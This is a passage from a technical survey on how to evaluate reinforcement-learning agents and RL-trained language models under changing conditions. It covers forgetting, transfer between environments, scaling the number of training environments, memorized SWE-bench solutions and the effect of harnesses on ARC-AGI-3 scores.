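The frequency of changes needs its own comparison, as the two robots with sliding loads show. Some intervals between changes should be shorter than the agent's recovery time. At least one test should also restore the original conditions to measure how much the agent has forgotten. Run and Ding recommend varying both how often the environment changes and how easily the agent can notice the changes.

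Researchers also need to say whether the agent keeps learning after the change, and they can test a frozen copy to find out whether learning helps. In the grid, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.96 to 0.75 after the rewards changed. A frozen copy doesn't use rewards, so it would presumably have stayed near 0.96, which would mean that continued learning caused the whole drop.

Results also depend on whether the agent keeps its stored experience after a change. Continual World empties the agent's replay buffer at every change, and the agent then usually explores at random for a while. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this was a major reason agents sometimes gained little from practising the same task twice. Keeping the buffer, or exploring with the current policy, improved the result. If a report doesn't say whether the buffer was emptied, it is hard to tell whether poor results come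 from the learning method or the reset.

The agent may also receive signals about the task. Continual World gives it a separate output layer for each task, which reveals the current task and when a new one begins. Meinert and colleagues want to test agents without such signals and without resets that undo the consequences of their actions. They add that tuning a method on complete lifetimes leaks information that an agent with only one life couldn't have, which is another reason to use separate sequences for tuning and testing.

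Comparing an agent's performance after a change only with its earlier performance can hide a loss if the agent was still improving. PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.76 after its view shifted, but it was higher still in runs without the shift, so the rise doesn't show that PPO was completely robust. A no-change run shows what the agent would have achieved otherwise, and fresh agents trained only under the new conditions show how hard those conditions are.

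| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent, no change | 0.95 |
| Original agent, after the change | 0.75 |
| Fresh agent, trained for as long as the original has had since the change | 0.60 |
| Fresh agent, trained until it stops improving | 0.80 |

The original agent's score fell by 0.20, to 0.75, after the change. About 0.15 of that loss seems to come from harder conditions, since even a fully trained fresh agent reaches only 0.80. The original agent could still recover the remaining 0.05. Its earlier experience is clearly useful, because a fresh agent with the same amount of new practice scores 0.15 lower. If that fresh agent had scored 0.78 instead, the operator would do better to discard the old policy and train a new one after a change of this kind.

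## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Training a new large language model after every change is expensive. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage known as *pre-training*, and reinforcement learning only adjusts it afterwards. Researchers usually measure the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing the model before and after it, instead of comparing the model with a fresh agent.

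### Tasks that a program can check

The model receives a written task and writes an answer, and a program checks the answer and returns a reward. In longer tasks, the model writes an action, such as a search query or a move in a game, reads the result and continues until it finishes or runs out of turns. It usually has access to the earlier turns, so it has memory within the episode.

Many recent studies use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 point and failure 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

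In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) define a *verifiable environment* as a question template combined with a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty and a program that checks answers. They built 400, including one that asks the model to sort a list of numbers. The checker doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. For Sudoku, the generator hides cells of a finished grid, and the checker only has to apply the rules. Once the model solves 90% of the problems at the current highest difficulty, the environment adds a harder level so that the model still fails some attempts.

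The context of such a puzzle is its type, difficulty and random seed. For a coding agent, the context is a code repository and the bug to fix. For a web agent, it is a website and a customer's request. In a game, it is the level.

| Test after training on short lists to sort | Relation to the training tasks |
|---|---|
| New lists of the same lengths | IID |
| Longer lists | OOD, extrapolation on an ordinal factor |
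| Sudoku | OOD, a new value of a cardinal factor |
| Questions that need a live search engine | OOD, and non-stationary if the search results change |

Scores from different dates are hard to compare when agents use a live tool, such as a search engine, because the tool can change. If an agent scores 60 in March and its successor scores 70 in September, some or all of the gain may come from a better search engine. Running the old agent again in September would show how much of the gain comes from the tool.

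A test on new types of puzzle isn't always OOD either. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments and tested them on 50 others, picking both groups at random from the same 400. They call this an OOD test, but if each environment counts as one draw, it is an IID test with 256 training contexts and doesn't show how the models would do on puzzles unlike any in the collection.

### Changed rules and changed pictures

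In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, with some SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

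In the first task, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through city streets. It chose between compass directions in training and between turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rules each time. Two further tests kept the training rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

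| Test | Start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In all six tests, reinforcement learning helped and further SFT hurt. The prompt states the rules, so the context is visible and the model has the information to follow them. Heavy SFT seems to teach the model to apply the training rule regardless of the prompt.

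The two rows for new directions count correct steps, not completed routes. If an agent gets 91.8% of steps right and its errors are independent, it would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time. The percentages for other cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so that test may have been small.

The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model's answers were too rambling to score, and after too much, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rules. The model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker, and the gain under new card values fell from 6.0 points with ten attempts to 0.5 with one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of feedback during the test.

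*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the generalization gap. If filtering works, RL's advantage comes partly from the examples a model learns from, and less from the learning algorithm.

### From one kind of puzzle to another

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide more than 100 puzzle generators with automatic checks, grouped into categories such as algebra, logic and games. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from that category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra and 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, but by only 2.0 in cognition and 3.3 in games. Each test had 50 problems and three runs, so a gain of 3.3 points is about five more correct answers out of 150.

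Transfer between categories was often larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Some transfer was slightly negative. Training on algebra lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of visual puzzles written out as text, from 6.5% to 4.2%, and training on logic lowered accuracy on games from 8.4% to 7.6%.

Some of the gains may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Training gave a separate reward for presenting answers in the required format, and the models quickly learned to do so. The test scores exclude that reward, but a checker may still reject a correct answer that it can't parse. A model trained only to use the right format would be a useful control.

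The results also depend on the model. Qwen's score on MATH, an established collection of problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2% after it was trained on generated mathematics puzzles. The score of a Llama model of about the same size rose from 45.1% to 46.2%, which is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, a collection of easier word problems, both models gained half a point, also within the margin of error.

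### From one environment to another

Two studies from 2026 trained agents in one text-based environment and tested them in others, but reached different conclusions about the average effect. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used five environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the change in score, in points.

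| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others. Training transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks.

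The averages combine large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both environments reward good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But training on BabyAI raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so reliance on the list can't be the whole explanation.

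They also trained agents in one environment after another, which makes the training distribution non-stationary. When an agent trained on WebShop went on to TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, far less forgetting than fine-tuning caused in Continual World. However, scores can still fall in environments outside the training sequence. When an agent trained on TextCraft went on to BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. A forgetting score computed only on TextCraft and BabyAI would not include this drop.

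Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that agents mostly performed worse than the starting model in environments they hadn't trained in. In one set of experiments, they trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agent in each of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated science laboratory SciWorld) and tested it in the other three. All twelve scores were below the starting model's, by 4.4 points on average.

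The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some initial training. For the twelve comparisons, this included supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, so a later drop in performance in one of these environments is partly forgetting. Xi and colleagues started from models without such training.

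The earlier SFT strongly affected how well models kept their performance on one environment after training on another. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban, WebShop success fell by 11% in relative terms if the SFT had covered WebShop, and by 56% if the starting model had received only a little reinforcement learning on WebShop. The pattern reversed for Sokoban, which the SFT had not covered. Training on WebShop lowered Sokoban success by 36% after the SFT and slightly raised it without the SFT.

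Liu and colleagues noticed that agents trained in environments with long descriptions and long solutions generalised better. With only four environments, many other differences could explain this pattern, so they tested the effect of longer descriptions directly by inserting irrelevant text into half the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read about a monitor showing a shopping page. Success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, by 2.8 points on average, but it exceeded the starting model's in only one, so the extra text mainly reduced the harm that training did to performance in other environments.

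### More environments or more practice in each?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one environment from adding environments. Adding tasks improves the agent's expected return in that environment, but a general agent needs a high average return over a distribution of environments. A designer with a fixed training budget has to choose between adding tasks and adding environments.

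Zeng and colleagues trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup. For all four models, accuracy on the 50 held-out environments rose with each increase in the number of training environments. A shortage of problems can't explain the lower accuracy with smaller collections, because even one environment can generate unlimited problems. Test performance on CoinRun and Procgen rises similarly with the number of training levels, but here each environment is a whole type of puzzle rather than a level.

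*Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments for agents that use software tools from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains beyond 500 environments. About half of the improvement came from a web-search benchmark, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so its gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

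Training on more environments can also make an agent worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that use images as well as text, with 256 samples from each environment. OOD success peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the number of samples rose from 15,360 to 40,960. In-distribution success also fell, from 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160, so the agents may have had trouble learning so many environments together, which is a different problem from failing to generalise. A method for constructing the training distribution outperformed training on all the environments.

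The studies differ in too many ways to establish a single best number of environments. Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand and adjusted the difficulty throughout training, which may have prevented a similar decline. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on unfamiliar mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The two training sets differed in both the kind of problem and the number of environments, so either could explain the result.

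### What the model has already read

In all these studies, "unseen" means absent from reinforcement learning. The designers know which tasks they used for reinforcement learning, but seldom know everything in the pre-training data. A puzzle that is OOD for reinforcement learning may be common on the web, and the pre-training data may even include solutions to some of the test problems. For those problems, the test is closer to singleton evaluation.

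SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to detect whether a model has seen test problems in training. It contains 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit published in February, used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew the solutions and had 15 turns to get each model to reveal what it remembered, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems.

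The audit also found faults in the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82 of the 500 in the full benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't mention.

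Contamination raises scores more when the tests are flawed. A model trained on the original repair may produce the required name, while an equally capable model that wasn't trained on it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, because the questioning showed that models had memorized some solutions but didn't measure how many points this added.

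OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". The page also notes that in February 2026 Epoch made a major upgrade to the software it uses to run models on the benchmark, so a higher score after that date may not come from a better model.

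### Withheld games and two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, so the benchmark also measures in-context adaptation. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, publishes some games and withholds others. The main scores come from a withheld set called Semi-Private. Members of the public can solve all the games.

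Keeping the test games private prevents a model from being trained on their solutions, but a developer can still train it on the public games or imitations of them. The test would then be closer to IID than to OOD, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened without knowing the training data.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best frontier model scored 0.37% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, and a revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

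The two results come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

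| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the memory changes the policy, even when the network's weights stay the same, so 62.7% and 99.9% are the scores of two different agents in the same games. The agents also use different reasoning settings. The harness makes a difference of 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting.

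ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools, which may matter more to a customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%.

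Other models also gain from a different harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using the Strands harness. This is comparable with the model's official 30.16% only if both tests used the same games.

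None of these scores isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the rise from 0.37% to 62.7% is between models from different companies. Measuring the contribution of reinforcement learning would require testing the same model before and after that training, with the same games, harness and reasoning effort.
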